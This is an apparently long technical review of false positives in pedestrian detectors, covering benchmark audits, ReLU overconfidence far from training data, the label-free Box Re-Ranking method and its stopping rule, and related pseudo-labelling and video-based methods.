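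Some benchmarks don't count these errors. The 2016 researchers relabelled Caltech and marked posters, statues and other human shapes as ignore regions, along with crowds and places where they couldn't rule out a person. Detections in these regions don't affect a detector's score. The Checkerboards detector's LAMR falls from 18.5% on the original labels to 15.8% on the revised ones. The revision also corrected misplaced boxes and added missing people, so the new ignore regions can account for only part of the improvement.

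EuroCity Persons, by contrast, counts boxes on pictures and reflections as errors. Braun and colleagues chose this strict rule with vehicles in mind, but they labeled these objects as a separate class so that other researchers can apply a more lenient rule. A detector that behaves identically on both datasets can therefore have a different false-positive rate on each.

Some apparent false positives are real people whom the annotators missed. Braun and colleagues found 230 of them by checking the detector's output at 0.3 false positives per image. At that rate, the daytime test set of about 12,000 images would produce about 3,600 apparent false positives, so roughly 6% of these were correct detections.

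Other errors disappear when the car moves. Objects at different distances can line up to look like a person from one position, but the resemblance disappears a moment later. Tracking detections from frame to frame can remove such errors, and Braun and colleagues cite an earlier study in which it cut false positives by up to 37%. Tracking should help less with posters, which keep their human shape as the car approaches.

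### Counting ghosts by rule

Manual sorting is hard to repeat for every new detector, so in work first presented in 2022, Feifel and colleagues defined their scale errors, localisation errors and ghosts by rules that a program can apply. The program checks for scale errors first. It counts a box as a scale error if the box's centre is off by no more than 20% of the label's width horizontally and 20% of the label's height vertically.

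For a person whose label is 40 by 100 pixels, the centre of the box can be off by 8 pixels sideways and 20 pixels vertically. A box around only the top fifth of that person has a centre 40 pixels too high and an IoU of 0.2, below the 0.25 needed for a localisation error, so it is classified as a ghost even though it sits on a real head. The earlier audits would have counted it as a localisation error because it touches a label. Ghost counts and background-error counts are therefore closely related but don't measure exactly the same thing.

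The 44 detectors, all trained on CityPersons, came from eleven training runs of each of four network designs. Runs of the same design differed only through randomness in their starting values and training. Duplicate and badly placed boxes had a large effect on the scores. Counting every false positive, instead of only ghosts, more than doubled the average miss rates for nearby, clearly visible pedestrians, to 4.5% for ResNet-50 with a feature pyramid and 3.8% for HRNet.

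For use in a car, Feifel and colleagues wanted a confidence threshold at which a detector misses none of these 348 nearby pedestrians in the test set. Seven of the 44 detectors still missed one person (0.29%) at 0.01, the lowest threshold the team allowed. The others could find everyone, but only while also reporting ghosts, and the lowest rate was the 0.48 per image mentioned above. At 20 images a second, that would be nearly ten ghosts a second, although many would be the same object seen again.

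The necessary threshold and the resulting number of ghosts varied widely between training runs of the same design. Neither the standard LAMR nor the version for nearby pedestrians predicted the number of ghosts. Feifel and colleagues concluded that developers have to set the threshold separately for each trained detector.

All four audits tested detectors on images from the same dataset as their training images. They show which errors remain on familiar streets but don't directly measure how many false alarms appear in a new city. The way a detector learns its scores gives good reason to expect more of them there.

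### Why an unfamiliar object can score high

During training, a detector learns to give people higher scores than the background in its source images. It doesn't learn a complete description of a person, because any feature that separates the two groups is enough. Suppose a detector relied on one feature, the strength of two vertical edges below a rounded top. People in the source images have a value of about 3 and background objects about 1. A simple rule that separates them is:

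$$\text{confidence}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2(x-2)}}$$

A typical person then gets a confidence of 0.88 and a typical background object gets 0.12. Suppose the car enters a city where an unfamiliar design of bollard has a feature value of 6. The bollard gets a confidence above 0.999, higher than the people, although it resembles neither group. Confidence in this example measures how far an object lies on the "person" side of the boundary, not whether the training images contained anything similar. If they had included such bollards labelled as background, training would have penalised the high score, and the detector would have had to use other features as well.

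Real networks use thousands of features, but a theorem shows that a large class of them has the same weakness. It comes from Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, and concerns networks built with ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear. It divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region the score for every class k is a linear function of the input x:

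$$f_k(x)=\langle v_k,x\rangle+a_k$$

Here the vector v and the number a are fixed within a region, and the angle brackets mean multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results.

The proof takes an input x and multiplies it by a growing number α, so that it moves outward along a straight line. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line that leaves one can never enter it again. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, each class score grows or shrinks at a constant rate. If k is the class with the largest value of ⟨v_k, x⟩ in that last region, the network's confidence in it is:

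$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k}e^{\,\alpha\langle v_l-v_k,\,x\rangle+a_l-a_k}}$$

Every bracket in the sum is negative, so each exponential shrinks towards zero as α grows, and the confidence approaches 1. The argument holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have exactly the same v in a region. The high confidence therefore comes from the network's form. Hein and colleagues prove that a radial basis function network, which builds its scores from bumps centred on training examples, assigns nearly equal confidence to every class far from its training data.

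The theorem doesn't cover transformers, whose attention layers are not piecewise linear. It also doesn't apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a maximum, so an image can't be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues therefore tested images within the valid range. They scaled up images of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident in some class, then clipped the pixel values back to that range. Normally trained networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of these images.

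Their tests with ordinary photographs are closer to what a detector faces in a new city. The table shows results for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A "pass" means the network's confidence is above the threshold that keeps 95% of CIFAR-10 test images. The last two columns show results for a network that was also trained on noise images and penalized for being confident about them or about slightly altered versions of them.

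| Test images | Mean confidence, normal training | Pass, normal training | Mean confidence, noise training | Pass, noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| House numbers | 80% | 78% | 26% | 12% |
| Classrooms | 74% | 67% | 75% | 68% |
| CIFAR-100 (other objects) | 76% | 72% | 76% | 71% |
| Random noise | 83% | 82% | 10% | 0% |

After normal training, the network is less confident on unfamiliar images, but still confident enough that most of them pass. Training on noise fixes this for noise and mostly for house numbers. It makes almost no difference for classrooms or other objects, which look more like the training photographs. An unfamiliar bollard on an ordinary street is probably more like these images than like noise.

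These were image classifiers, which had to choose one of the ten classes for every image. A pedestrian detector is also trained on many examples of a background class, so it may reject more unfamiliar objects than the table suggests. How much this helps depends on how closely the new objects resemble the background it was trained on. Overconfidence far from the training data also can't explain every false alarm. A poster of a person, for example, gets a high score because it closely resembles the people in the training images.

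*FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a study of how to evaluate detectors on unknown objects, explains that a detector may either ignore an object from outside its classes or report it as a known class with a score above the threshold. A pedestrian detector should ignore a bollard, and reporting it as a pedestrian is a false alarm. The study also notes that developers usually choose the threshold that gives the best average precision on test images containing the known classes. This choice does not depend on how high unfamiliar objects will score.

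Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfident networks, divides the class scores by a constant before converting them to confidences. With only two classes, pedestrian and background, this lowers all the high confidences but keeps the boxes in the same order. If a bollard scored higher than a real pedestrian before the correction, it still does afterwards, so no threshold can remove the bollard and keep the pedestrian.

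## Box re-ranking: removing false positives without labels

Removing such a bollard requires changing the order of the boxes. Box re-ranking tries to do this using only a trained detector and unlabelled images from the new place. Chen, Guo and colleagues at Zhejiang University and the research institute of Hikvision, a surveillance camera maker, presented the method in *Box Re-Ranking* (2021). In one of their examples, an indoor camera meant to warn of intruders keeps raising the alarm over goldfish. Its detector was trained on MS COCO, which provided no examples of goldfish.

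The method is source-free, meaning that it doesn't use the original training images, which may be private and are too numerous to store on a camera. Those images also couldn't solve the goldfish problem, because they contain no goldfish. Examples of what is not a person in the new place have to come from unlabelled images taken there. An overlapping group of researchers had already adapted detectors without source images by treating the detector's own output as noisy labels, in *A Free Lunch for Unsupervised Domain Adaptive Object Detection without Source Data* (2020).

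### From clusters to training labels

The method starts by running the source detector, M_s, on a set X of target images. This gives a list of boxes b, each with a confidence score c:

$$\{(b,c)\}=M_s(X)$$

In the pedestrian experiments, M_s is a YOLOv3 detector trained on MS COCO. Boxes with a score of 0.1 or less are discarded.

The remaining boxes go into 100 clusters according to what they look like to the network. YOLOv3 has three output branches, for objects of different sizes. For each box, the method reads off the features at the box's centre in the second-to-last layer of each branch and joins them into one vector f(b). The k-means algorithm then looks for 100 centre points μ and assigns every box n to a cluster y_n so that the vectors lie as close as possible to their centres:

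$$\min_{\mu,\,y}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lVert f(b_n)-\mu_{y_n}\rVert^2$$

The detector uses the same features to predict each box's size and shape, so boxes in a cluster tend to be similar in size and shape as well as content.

Each cluster then gets a single score, the mean confidence of the boxes in it. If Ω_k is the set of boxes in cluster k, the score is:

$$\bar c_k=\frac{1}{|\Omega_k|}\sum_{n\in\Omega_k}c_n$$

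Averaging the scores in a cluster reduces the effect of a single mistaken high score. A tree trunk that happens to score 0.97 in one frame will probably share a cluster with many similar trunks that scored much lower.

Every cluster with a mean above 0.95 receives the label "pedestrian", and every other cluster receives the label "background". The second group contains many real people, whom the method deliberately mislabels for now. Boxes that fit poorly into their cluster get no label, and training ignores them. The network then trains on these pseudo-labels for five passes through the target images, minimising a weighted sum of two losses:

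$$L=L_{\text{conf}}+\lambda L_{\text{loc}}$$

The first penalises wrong confidence scores and the second penalises badly placed boxes. For the second, the method treats the source detector's own boxes as correct, because Chen and colleagues consider placement errors much less serious than classification errors.

After training, the new detector scores the same images again. Each original box takes the score of the new box that overlaps it most if their IoU is above 0.3, and a score of zero otherwise. The method averages these scores within each cluster as before and relabels the three highest-scoring background clusters as pedestrians. It then resets the network to the source weights and trains it again with the updated labels. Because of the resets, mislabelling real people in an early round affects later rounds only through the choice of clusters. About ten rounds, or 50 passes through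 the images, were enough in the experiments.

The table shows a possible run of this process on an invented set of 115 boxes in five clusters. To keep the example simple, one cluster changes label in each round, and every box has the mean score of its cluster. A "P" marks the clusters labeled as pedestrians during that round's training.

| Cluster | Boxes | Source detector | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
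|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly visible people | 60 | 0.97 | 0.98 P | 0.98 P | 0.98 P | 0.98 P |
| Distant people | 20 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.90 P | 0.91 P | 0.91 P |
| Partly hidden people | 15 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.85 P | 0.86 P |
| Tree trunks | 5 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.80 P |
| Bollards | 15 | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Boxes above 0.4 | | 100 | 60 | 80 | 95 | 100 |

The source detector ranks the bollards above the distant people. In round 0, both are labelled as background, but the bollards' score falls much further because the network can lower it without also lowering the score of the clearly visible people, who are still labelled as pedestrians. Distant people share many features with the clearly visible people, so lowering one group's score lowers the other's too.

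### Learning from positives and unlabelled examples

Chen and colleagues connect their method to positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a classifier when only some positive examples have labels and everything else is an unlabelled mixture of positives and negatives. Here, the clusters above 0.95 are the known positives and all the other boxes are the mixture.

A short calculation shows why treating the whole mixture as negative can still give the right order. Let y = 1 mean that a box contains a person, and s = 1 that the box has a pedestrian label. If only people receive the label, then for a box with appearance x:

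$$P(s=1\mid x)=P(s=1\mid y=1,\,x)\;P(y=1\mid x)$$

A network trained on these labels learns the left-hand side. Suppose every person, whatever they look like, has a 50% chance of receiving the label. The first factor on the right is then always 0.5. A shape that is a person 90% of the time gets a score of 0.45, and one that is a person 10% of the time gets 0.05. Both scores are too low, but the shape that is more likely to be a person still gets the higher score.

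In box re-ranking, people's chances of being labelled are far from equal, because the first labels go to those the source detector found easiest. If partly hidden people have only a 5% chance of a label, a partly hidden shape that is a person 90% of the time scores 0.045, just below the score of the shape that is a person 10% of the time. Later rounds can correct some of this, because once distant people have their labels back, the people who resemble them score higher, and so on through the clusters. But people who look unlike anyone already labelled may never get their labels back.

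The calculation also assumes that no false box gets a pedestrian label at the start. An unfamiliar object can score above 0.95, as the bollards did in the earlier example. A cluster of such objects would start with the pedestrian label, and the method has no step that removes it. Training would then make the detector score them even higher. *Decoupled Pipeline with Proposal Reranking and Score Fusion* (2026), a study of detecting marine species, describes the same problem in a different system, where training on a model's own detections reinforced its false positives unless the model was already accurate and well calibrated on the new images.

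Other researchers have treated the unlabelled mixture more cautiously. *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem* (Yang, Liang and Carin, 2020) drops the assumption that every unlabelled region is background, so that detectors can be trained on datasets where annotators overlooked some objects. Box re-ranking keeps the assumption because treating unlabelled regions as background lowers the scores of unfamiliar objects. *Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning via Noise Negative Sample Self-correction* (2023) warns that choosing negatives with an ad hoc threshold mislabels some positives, and that these errors can build up during training. It proposes learning from the easy cases first. Box re-ranking does something similar with positives, starting from the surest clusters and gradually adding the others.

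### When to stop

With each round, more clusters move to the pedestrian side. The first to move should be mostly people, but if the process continues for long enough, it will also relabel the bollards. Someone with labelled target images could simply pick the round with the best score. Box re-ranking has none, so it uses a rule called box number alignment. Let C(M) be the number of boxes that a detector M scores above 0.4 on a separate set of unlabelled target images, after non-maximum suppression. The method stops at the first round i for which:

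$$C(M_i)\ge C(M_s)$$

It stops once the adapted detector reports at least as many boxes as the source detector did. Chen and colleagues reason that false positives in a new place usually come with missed pedestrians, so the adapted detector can replace some false boxes with boxes around people and still report the same number.

In the invented example, the count reaches 100 in round 3, assuming the boxes are counted on the same images. The source detector detected 80 people and produced 20 false boxes. The adapted detector detects 95 people and produces 5 false boxes. This is a large improvement, but stopping a round earlier would have left no false boxes. The tree trunks also return with a score of 0.80, up from 0.50 originally, because the last round trained the detector to classify them as pedestrians.

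The result depends on how many missed people the method can recover. Suppose the source detector reports T people and F false boxes with scores above 0.4, and R missed people have boxes that the method can raise above 0.4. If the clusters move in the ideal order, with all the people first, and R is no larger than F, the method ends with T + R people and F − R false boxes, removing one false box for each person it recovers. The table shows four cases.

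| People reported at first | False boxes at first | Recoverable misses | People at the end | False boxes at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 15 | 95 | 5 |
| 40 | 60 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 95 | 5 | 15 | 100 | 0 |

In the second row, false boxes outnumber people. After 50 people, the count is only half of what the rule requires, so the method keeps relabelling background clusters until it has put back 50 false boxes. Precision rises only from 40% to 50%, even though the ranking was perfect. This is roughly the situation of a detector in a city full of unfamiliar street furniture, where false alarms are the main problem. The third row is a room with goldfish and no people, where the rule would require the method to put back every false box. In practice, the method might fail earlier there because it has no real people to start from. In the last row, the process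 ends too soon and leaves ten recoverable people below the threshold.

The source detector would satisfy the rule without any adaptation, because the rule compares a detector's total number of boxes with the source detector's. A matching total therefore doesn't show that a detector has improved. The rule works only because the process starts with too few boxes and adds the most person-like clusters first.

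The quantity that the rule estimates is called the class prior in research on positive-unlabelled learning. It is the share of positives among all the examples, and many methods need to know it. Nakajima and Sugiyama (2021), in *Positive-Unlabeled Classification under Class-Prior Shift*, note that most of these methods assume the same share in training and in use, which often isn't true. According to *Positive-Unlabeled Classification under Class Prior Shift and Asymmetric Error* (2018), the new share can't be estimated without data from the new setting. Box re-ranking has unlabelled data from the new setting, but it uses the source detector's own count as its estimate of the number of people. That count is right only if the number of false boxes happens to equal the number of missed people.

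*Prior shift estimation for positive unlabeled data* (2025) offers a more principled way to estimate the share of positives. It compares the distributions of whole datasets without classifying individual examples, and its estimate provably converges to the true share as the data grow. This kind of estimator might improve the stopping rule, but it usually relies on the assumption that positives and negatives each look the same as before and only their proportions change. That assumption fails if the new environment has a new design of bollard, because the negatives then look different.

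### Results on four pedestrian datasets

Chen and colleagues adapted the same COCO-trained detector to Caltech, CityPersons, KITTI and KAIST, with the same settings each time. They tested KAIST's colour and thermal images separately. The table gives log-average miss rates, where lower is better. "Best round" is the result when the researchers used labelled images to choose when to stop, and the oracle is the same detector trained on the target labels. The last column shows how much of the gap between the source detector and the oracle the method closed with its own stopping rule. On Caltech, that is (20.06 − 14.76) / (20.06 − 11.25), or 60%.

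| Test images | Source detector | Box re-ranking | Best round | Oracle | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech, reasonable | 20.06 | 14.76 | 13.57 | 11.25 | 60% |
| CityPersons, reasonable | 22.50 | 17.04 | 14.83 | 13.01 | 58% |
| KITTI, moderate | 50.37 | 46.46 | 41.85 | 28.55 | 18% |
| KAIST colour, day | 39.53 | 32.27 | 32.94 | 26.33 | 55% |
| KAIST colour, night | 46.57 | 43.38 | 41.78 | 40.77 | 55% |
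| KAIST thermal, day | 74.33 | 57.11 | 54.29 | 28.03 | 37% |
| KAIST thermal, night | 58.45 | 37.64 | 32.43 | 11.63 | 44% |

The method improves the score in every test, and on Caltech, CityPersons and the KAIST colour images it closes more than half of the gap without labels. The largest absolute gain, almost 21 points, is on thermal images at night, which look very different from the colour photographs in COCO, but the adapted detector's miss rate there is still more than three times the oracle's.

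The results are weakest on KITTI, partly because of the stopping rule. The best round would have closed 39% of the gap, but stopping when the rule did lost more than half of the possible improvement. The loss was much smaller on Caltech. Chen and colleagues' plot of the miss rate by round shows it falling at first, then rising as false clusters are added to the pedestrian side, as in the invented example.

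On KAIST colour images by day, the "best round" has a miss rate of 32.94, which is worse than the 32.27 from the round chosen by the unsupervised rule. The researchers probably chose one best round for day and night together, since that round has the lower miss rate at night and a slightly lower average over the two (37.4 against 37.8). The "best round" column is therefore not a strict upper limit on performance in each test.

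The remaining gap to the oracle seems to consist mostly of people whom the source detector barely detected. Chen and colleagues suggest this, and their CityPersons results support it. On clearly visible pedestrians, the miss rate falls from 12.19 to 8.60, close to the oracle's 8.28. On heavily occluded pedestrians, it falls only from 84.77 to 78.84, while the oracle reaches 45.27. Box re-ranking can change the scores of existing boxes, but it cannot recover a person for whom the source detector produced no box scoring above 0.1. Some of the gap may also come from labelling style, which only the oracle could learn.

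The scores don't show how many false alarms disappeared, because the log-average miss rate mixes them with missed people and the tables don't give the number of false boxes at a fixed threshold. The scores also don't show whether the detector got worse at finding any particular group of people, such as wheelchair users, after adaptation. That could happen without changing the total count if a small cluster of unusual-looking people kept its background label while a cluster of false boxes took its place. The stopping rule also seems to have had an easy test. The paper lists only training and validation images for each dataset, so the researchers apparently counted boxes on the same images they used for the final scores.

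A better starting detector may matter more than the adaptation. Hasan and colleagues' Cascade R-CNN, trained on EuroCity Persons, scored 10.9 on CityPersons without any adaptation (lower is better). The adapted YOLOv3 scored 17.04, and its oracle scored 13.01. The two approaches could be combined, but nobody appears to have tried box re-ranking on a detector that already transfers well.

### What the clusters contribute

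To test whether the clusters matter, Chen and colleagues ran a version on Caltech that ranks each box separately. When they used labels to choose the stopping point, its miss rate was 15.12, compared with 13.57 with clusters and 20.06 for the source detector. About three quarters of the improvement therefore remained without clustering. The clusters still helped, probably because they kept isolated, high-scoring false boxes out of the first set of positives.

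Clusters are most useful when the same kind of false positive recurs, as it does with a fixed surveillance camera, which records the same few objects all day. A car passes each tree only once, but a city's bollards and signs often share a design, so they could still form their own clusters. Posters are harder to remove because they could easily share a cluster with real people, and re-ranking has to move all the boxes in a cluster together.

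### The goldfish test

None of the public datasets was designed to test false positives from unfamiliar objects, so the researchers collected their own images of the room with the goldfish. The source detector gave the goldfish an average pedestrian confidence of 0.77 and a maximum of 0.99. Few people appear in these images, so the researchers combined the images with Caltech and adapted the detector to the combined set.

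After adaptation, the detector's average confidence for the fish was 0.01. The log-average miss rate fell from 26.73 to 15.46 on the mixed dataset and from 20.06 to 14.76 on Caltech alone. Adding the fish therefore raised the source detector's miss rate by 6.7 points but the adapted detector's by only 0.7. This is the clearest evidence that the method can remove a specific, repeated false alarm that was absent from the original training data.

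The test also suited the method in two ways. The fish scored 0.77 on average, well below the 0.95 a box needed to be treated as a pedestrian at the start. The Caltech images also supplied both the pedestrians to start from and the missed pedestrians needed to restore the box count after the fish were removed. The original surveillance problem, a room with fish and hardly any people, provides neither group of pedestrians. Someone using the method there would have to mix in images from elsewhere, as the researchers did, or replace the stopping rule.

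### Comparison with other methods on cars

No earlier method had the same aim, so the researchers compared box re-ranking with other adaptation methods on two standard car-detection tests. Both tests use Faster R-CNN and report average precision, where higher is better. When the detector was adapted from KITTI to Cityscapes, box re-ranking raised the score from 36.4 to 44.2, compared with 43.9 for the best of five rival methods and 58.5 for the oracle. When it was adapted to Cityscapes from Sim10k, a set of computer-generated street scenes, box re-ranking raised the score from 33.7 to 44.0, compared with 43.0 for the best of three rivals.

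The first lead is only 0.3 points, though most of the rivals had the advantage of using the source images. The second comparison probably contains a mistake, because all three rivals have exactly the same scores as in the first (38.5, 43.0 and 42.1) although the source images are completely different. The researchers may have copied the figures from one table to the other. An error in those figures would affect the claim to have beaten the other methods on Sim10k, but not the gain over the source detector.

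### Publication and later work

Chen and colleagues posted the preprint on 1 February 2021 and have not revised it. By July 2024, the computer-science bibliography dblp listed no journal or conference version, so the paper may never have passed peer review. No independent replication seems to exist, so the results rest on one group's experiments and its goldfish images, which the group said it planned to release later. *A Full-Stage Refined Proposal Algorithm for Suppressing False Positives* (2025) still describes false positives in pedestrian detection as a challenge "yet to be effectively resolved".

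The idea of matching a number of boxes soon reappeared in a different form. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Label Matching Semi-Supervised Object Detection*, present a method called LabelMatch. Six of its nine authors had also worked on box re-ranking, though the paper doesn't cite it. LabelMatch addresses the case in which people have labelled some images and left others from the same source unlabelled. Instead of deciding when to stop, it uses a count to decide which of the detector's boxes should become pseudo-labels. If the N_l labelled images contain n_c objects of class c, then N_u unlabelled images should contain about:

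$$n_c\cdot\frac{N_u}{N_l}$$

LabelMatch uses the labelled images to estimate how many objects of each class the unlabelled images contain, then sets each class's score threshold to keep that many boxes. Suppose 1,000 labelled images contain 3,000 people. For 5,000 unlabelled images, the estimate would be 15,000 people, so LabelMatch would keep the 15,000 highest-scoring person boxes. It updates the threshold as the detector improves.

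This count comes from human labels, so the detector's false positives can't inflate it as they can in box number alignment. But it is only correct if the unlabelled images contain as many people as the labelled ones. The table shows average precision when they don't, with the count taken from one dataset and applied to another. For comparison, it also shows the result of each test with the true numbers from the target labels, which a real user wouldn't have.

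| Source and target | Objects per image, assumed | Objects per image, true | Score with assumed numbers | Score with true numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI to Cityscapes, cars | 4.3 | 9.6 | 51.0 | 52.2 |
| Sim10k to Cityscapes, cars | 5.8 | 9.6 | 52.7 | 53.8 |
| Cityscapes to BDD100K, seven classes | 18.5 | 13.9 | 38.8 | 44.5 |

In the first test, the assumed number of cars was less than half the true number, but the score fell by only 1.2 points. In the third, the score fell by 5.7 points, mostly in the rarer classes. The score for motorcycles dropped from 38.6 to 25.7, while the score for people dropped only from 44.8 to 42.9.

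Box re-ranking may be more sensitive to a wrong count than these results suggest, for two reasons. First, LabelMatch treats only the top fifth of the boxes it keeps as fully reliable and the others as uncertain, and the LabelMatch paper credits this kind of safeguard for its robustness. Box re-ranking trains on all its pedestrian labels as if they were certain. Second, the assumed counts in the two car tests were too low, which is the safer error. A low count leaves out some real cars, whereas a count inflated by false positives forces the method to accept false boxes. In the one test where the assumed count was too high, the loss was larger, though the mix of classes had also changed.

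On the car tests, LabelMatch also scored well above box re-ranking, which reached 44.2 and 44.0. Part of the lead comes from a stronger source detector, which scored 42.2 on KITTI to Cityscapes before adaptation. Adaptation then added 8.8 points, compared with 7.8 for box re-ranking. Unlike box re-ranking, LabelMatch also needs the labelled source images.

*Predicting Class Distribution Shift for Reliable Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (Chapman, Dayoub and colleagues, 2023) estimates how common each class is in the new environment instead of reusing the class frequencies from the old one, as LabelMatch does. The idea is that pedestrians should be more common on a city street than on a highway. The method uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, to measure how well each image matches phrases such as "a photo of" a given class. Simple regression models, fitted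 to the labelled source images, then predict the class frequencies from these measurements. Using these predictions in LabelMatch improved on earlier methods by 4.7 points in a test with a large change in the mix of classes.

Predicting the ratio between classes is less helpful for a detector that looks only for pedestrians, because with one class the ratio is always 100%. The number of people per image would be useful, but Chapman and colleagues adjust it according to the detector's confidence, so it again depends on the detector's own scores. They also found that pseudo-labels were unreliable early in training even when the class distribution was perfectly accurate, and a correct count of people doesn't identify which boxes contain them.

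*Refined Pseudo labeling for Source-free Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2023) is closer to box re-ranking in its assumptions, since it also works without source images. It sets a threshold for each class from the number of boxes the detector reports for that class, with higher thresholds for common classes. Here too, any false pedestrians the detector reports count towards the pedestrian total.

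### Judging an adapted detector without labels

Deciding when to stop training is a problem for adaptation methods in general. In *Towards Unsupervised Model Selection for Domain Adaptive Object Detection*, Yu, Deng and colleagues (2024) saved versions of detectors during training with four adaptation methods and compared the last version with the best. In one case, the last version scored 28.35 and the best 47.44. Box number alignment was an early attempt to find the best version without labels, although three years later Yu and colleagues believed they were the first to evaluate adapted detectors without them.

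The proposed measure has two parts. The first adds small random changes to the network's weights and checks how much the boxes and scores change, since a detector that generalises well should be stable. The second compares the average features of each class in the source and target images. A good detector should produce similar features for cars in both sets of images, and clearly different ones for cars and people. Over twelve combinations of method and test, the versions chosen with this measure averaged 42.52, compared with 39.27 for the last version and 43.39 for the best.

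Yu and colleagues also tried a rule similar to box number alignment, which predicts a detector's accuracy from the share of its outputs with a confidence above 0.4. The versions chosen by this rule averaged 40.14, only 0.87 points better than the last version. This is weak evidence about box number alignment, because that method compares a count with the source detector's count instead of looking for the highest share. The result does suggest that confidence scores alone contain little information about which version is best.

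Several other measures are based on whether boxes stay in place. *Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments* (2024) switches off some of the network's features at random and measures how far the boxes move. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, choosing a version of the detector by this measure was slightly worse than taking the last version. Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, compare the boxes before and after non-maximum suppression. Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative Consensus Score*, alter each image slightly and check whether the boxes agree. They report more than 90% agreement with measures that use labels, in tests on KITTI and Open Images, a collection of everyday photographs.

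Stability is a questionable way to identify the false alarms that matter most for braking. If the detector classifies a bollard as a person with high confidence, it will probably produce the same box in every altered version of the image, so a measure based on agreement would rate that box as reliable.

Checking a small sample by hand avoids the problem. Anirudh and Turaga (2014), in *Interactively Test Driving an Object Detector*, found that a person who looks at a well-chosen 5–10% of the data can accurately estimate the share of false detections. In the constructed case with 40 people and 60 false boxes, someone who checked a tenth of a large set of such boxes would see that about six in ten were false, and could conclude that the adapted detector should report fewer boxes than before.

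If someone is going to look at target images anyway, the best use of their time may be to label a few completely. In *Simple Supervision Is Hard to Beat*, Zhang, Xu and Agrawal (2026) gave four source-free methods labels for 1% to 10% of the target images, chosen at random. For a target training set the size of CityPersons, 1% is about 30 images. Adding the labelled images to the training improved average precision by 1.7 to 18.3 points. They also tried ten more elaborate uses of the same labels, such as adjusting the thresholds to bring the class frequencies in the detector's pseudo-labels closer to those in the human labels. None of the ten consistently improved on the simple approach.

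## Learning from unlabelled driving video

Box re-ranking treats its target images as separate photographs. A car's camera records 20 or 30 images a second, so the same person or bollard appears in many consecutive frames from slightly different positions. If a detector reports a pedestrian in one frame and nothing at the same spot in the next, one of the two results is probably wrong, and the surrounding frames often show which. Video can therefore provide labels for a new place, including background labels, that single images can't.

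### Positives from the new place, negatives from the old

In an early study without this source of labels, *Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation for Pedestrian Detection*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2016) adapted a detector to three crowded scenes, using between 331 and 1,308 unlabelled images for each. Crowds hide most of the body, so the boxes mark only heads. The detector first runs on the target images, and each confident box becomes a positive label. The method then adds an equal number of background examples, chosen at random from the labelled source images rather than the target images. The detector trains on this mixture, labels the target images again, and repeats the process.

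Negatives from the source images are safe because human annotators have already marked the people in them. Negatives from the target images would have been riskier. In the first scene, the unadapted detector found only 19% of the people, so a large share of the places where it reported nothing contained someone.

Liu and colleagues also penalised the network when its average internal features on target samples drifted from those on source samples. They had noticed that samples with false labels lay further from the source average than correctly labelled ones. The table shows each version's results at the point where it best balanced precision and recall. The "positives only" version omits both the source negatives and the penalty.

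| Scene | People found, before | People found, after | False share of boxes, before | False share, positives only | False share, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.7% | 53.0% | 10.1% | 24.5% | 14.0% |
| 2 | 68.3% | 81.1% | 1.5% | 63.2% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 41.2% | 77.8% | 3.5% | 17.6% | 9.7% |

In scene 3, the number of false boxes rose from about 1.5 to about 8 for every 100 people present, because the detector reported far more boxes and its precision fell from 96.5% to 90.3%. The paper's summary, that recall rose by nearly 30% while precision stayed almost the same, understates this increase in false alarms.

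As with the goldfish, the source images contain no examples of an unfamiliar bollard, so if the detector scores one high enough to label it a pedestrian, no negative example counteracts the mistake. The penalty on average features may weaken this effect, but a few bollards among thousands of people barely change those averages.

### Detections that flicker

In *Unsupervised Hard Example Mining from Videos for Improved Object Detection*, Jin, RoyChowdhury and colleagues (2018) set out to collect background examples from new footage. They looked for detections that appear in one frame but have no match in the neighbouring frames, reasoning that a chance resemblance to a person rarely lasts into the next frame.

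A simple model shows which objects this test picks out. Suppose the detector reports an object in a share p of frames, independently from one frame to the next. The chance that a given detection has no match in the frame before or the frame after is then:

$$(1-p)^2$$

| Object | Share of frames with a detection | Detections with no match on either side |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow that briefly resembles a person | 10% | 81% |
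| Partly hidden person | 60% | 16% |
| Clearly visible person | 95% | 0.25% |
| Unfamiliar bollard | 99% | 0.01% |

Real frames are not independent, so isolated detections are rarer for every object, but the same objects should still produce them most often. The test finds objects that the detector picks up in some frames and misses in others. Jin and colleagues claim only that isolated detections are likely to be false, not that most false detections are isolated.

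For each detection that scores above 0.8, the matching procedure searches nearby frames for the patch most similar to the image inside the box. It searches up to five frames before and five after, within the area of the box enlarged by 100 pixels. It measures similarity by normalised cross-correlation, which compares the patterns of light and dark in two patches. A similarity below 0.5 doesn't count as a match, because something may have passed in front of the object. The procedure then compares the matched position with the detector's boxes in the adjacent frames. If none of them overlaps it with an IoU of at least 0.2, the detection becomes a hard negative, a background example that the detector currently gets wrong. Because this threshold is low, even a badly placed box in an adjacent frame is enough to confirm a person.

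Hard positives come from the opposite pattern, where the detector reports a person before and after a frame but not in it. Sometimes a passing object has actually hidden the person in that frame. In a manual check of 300 random frames, 83.13% of the pedestrian hard positives were correct.

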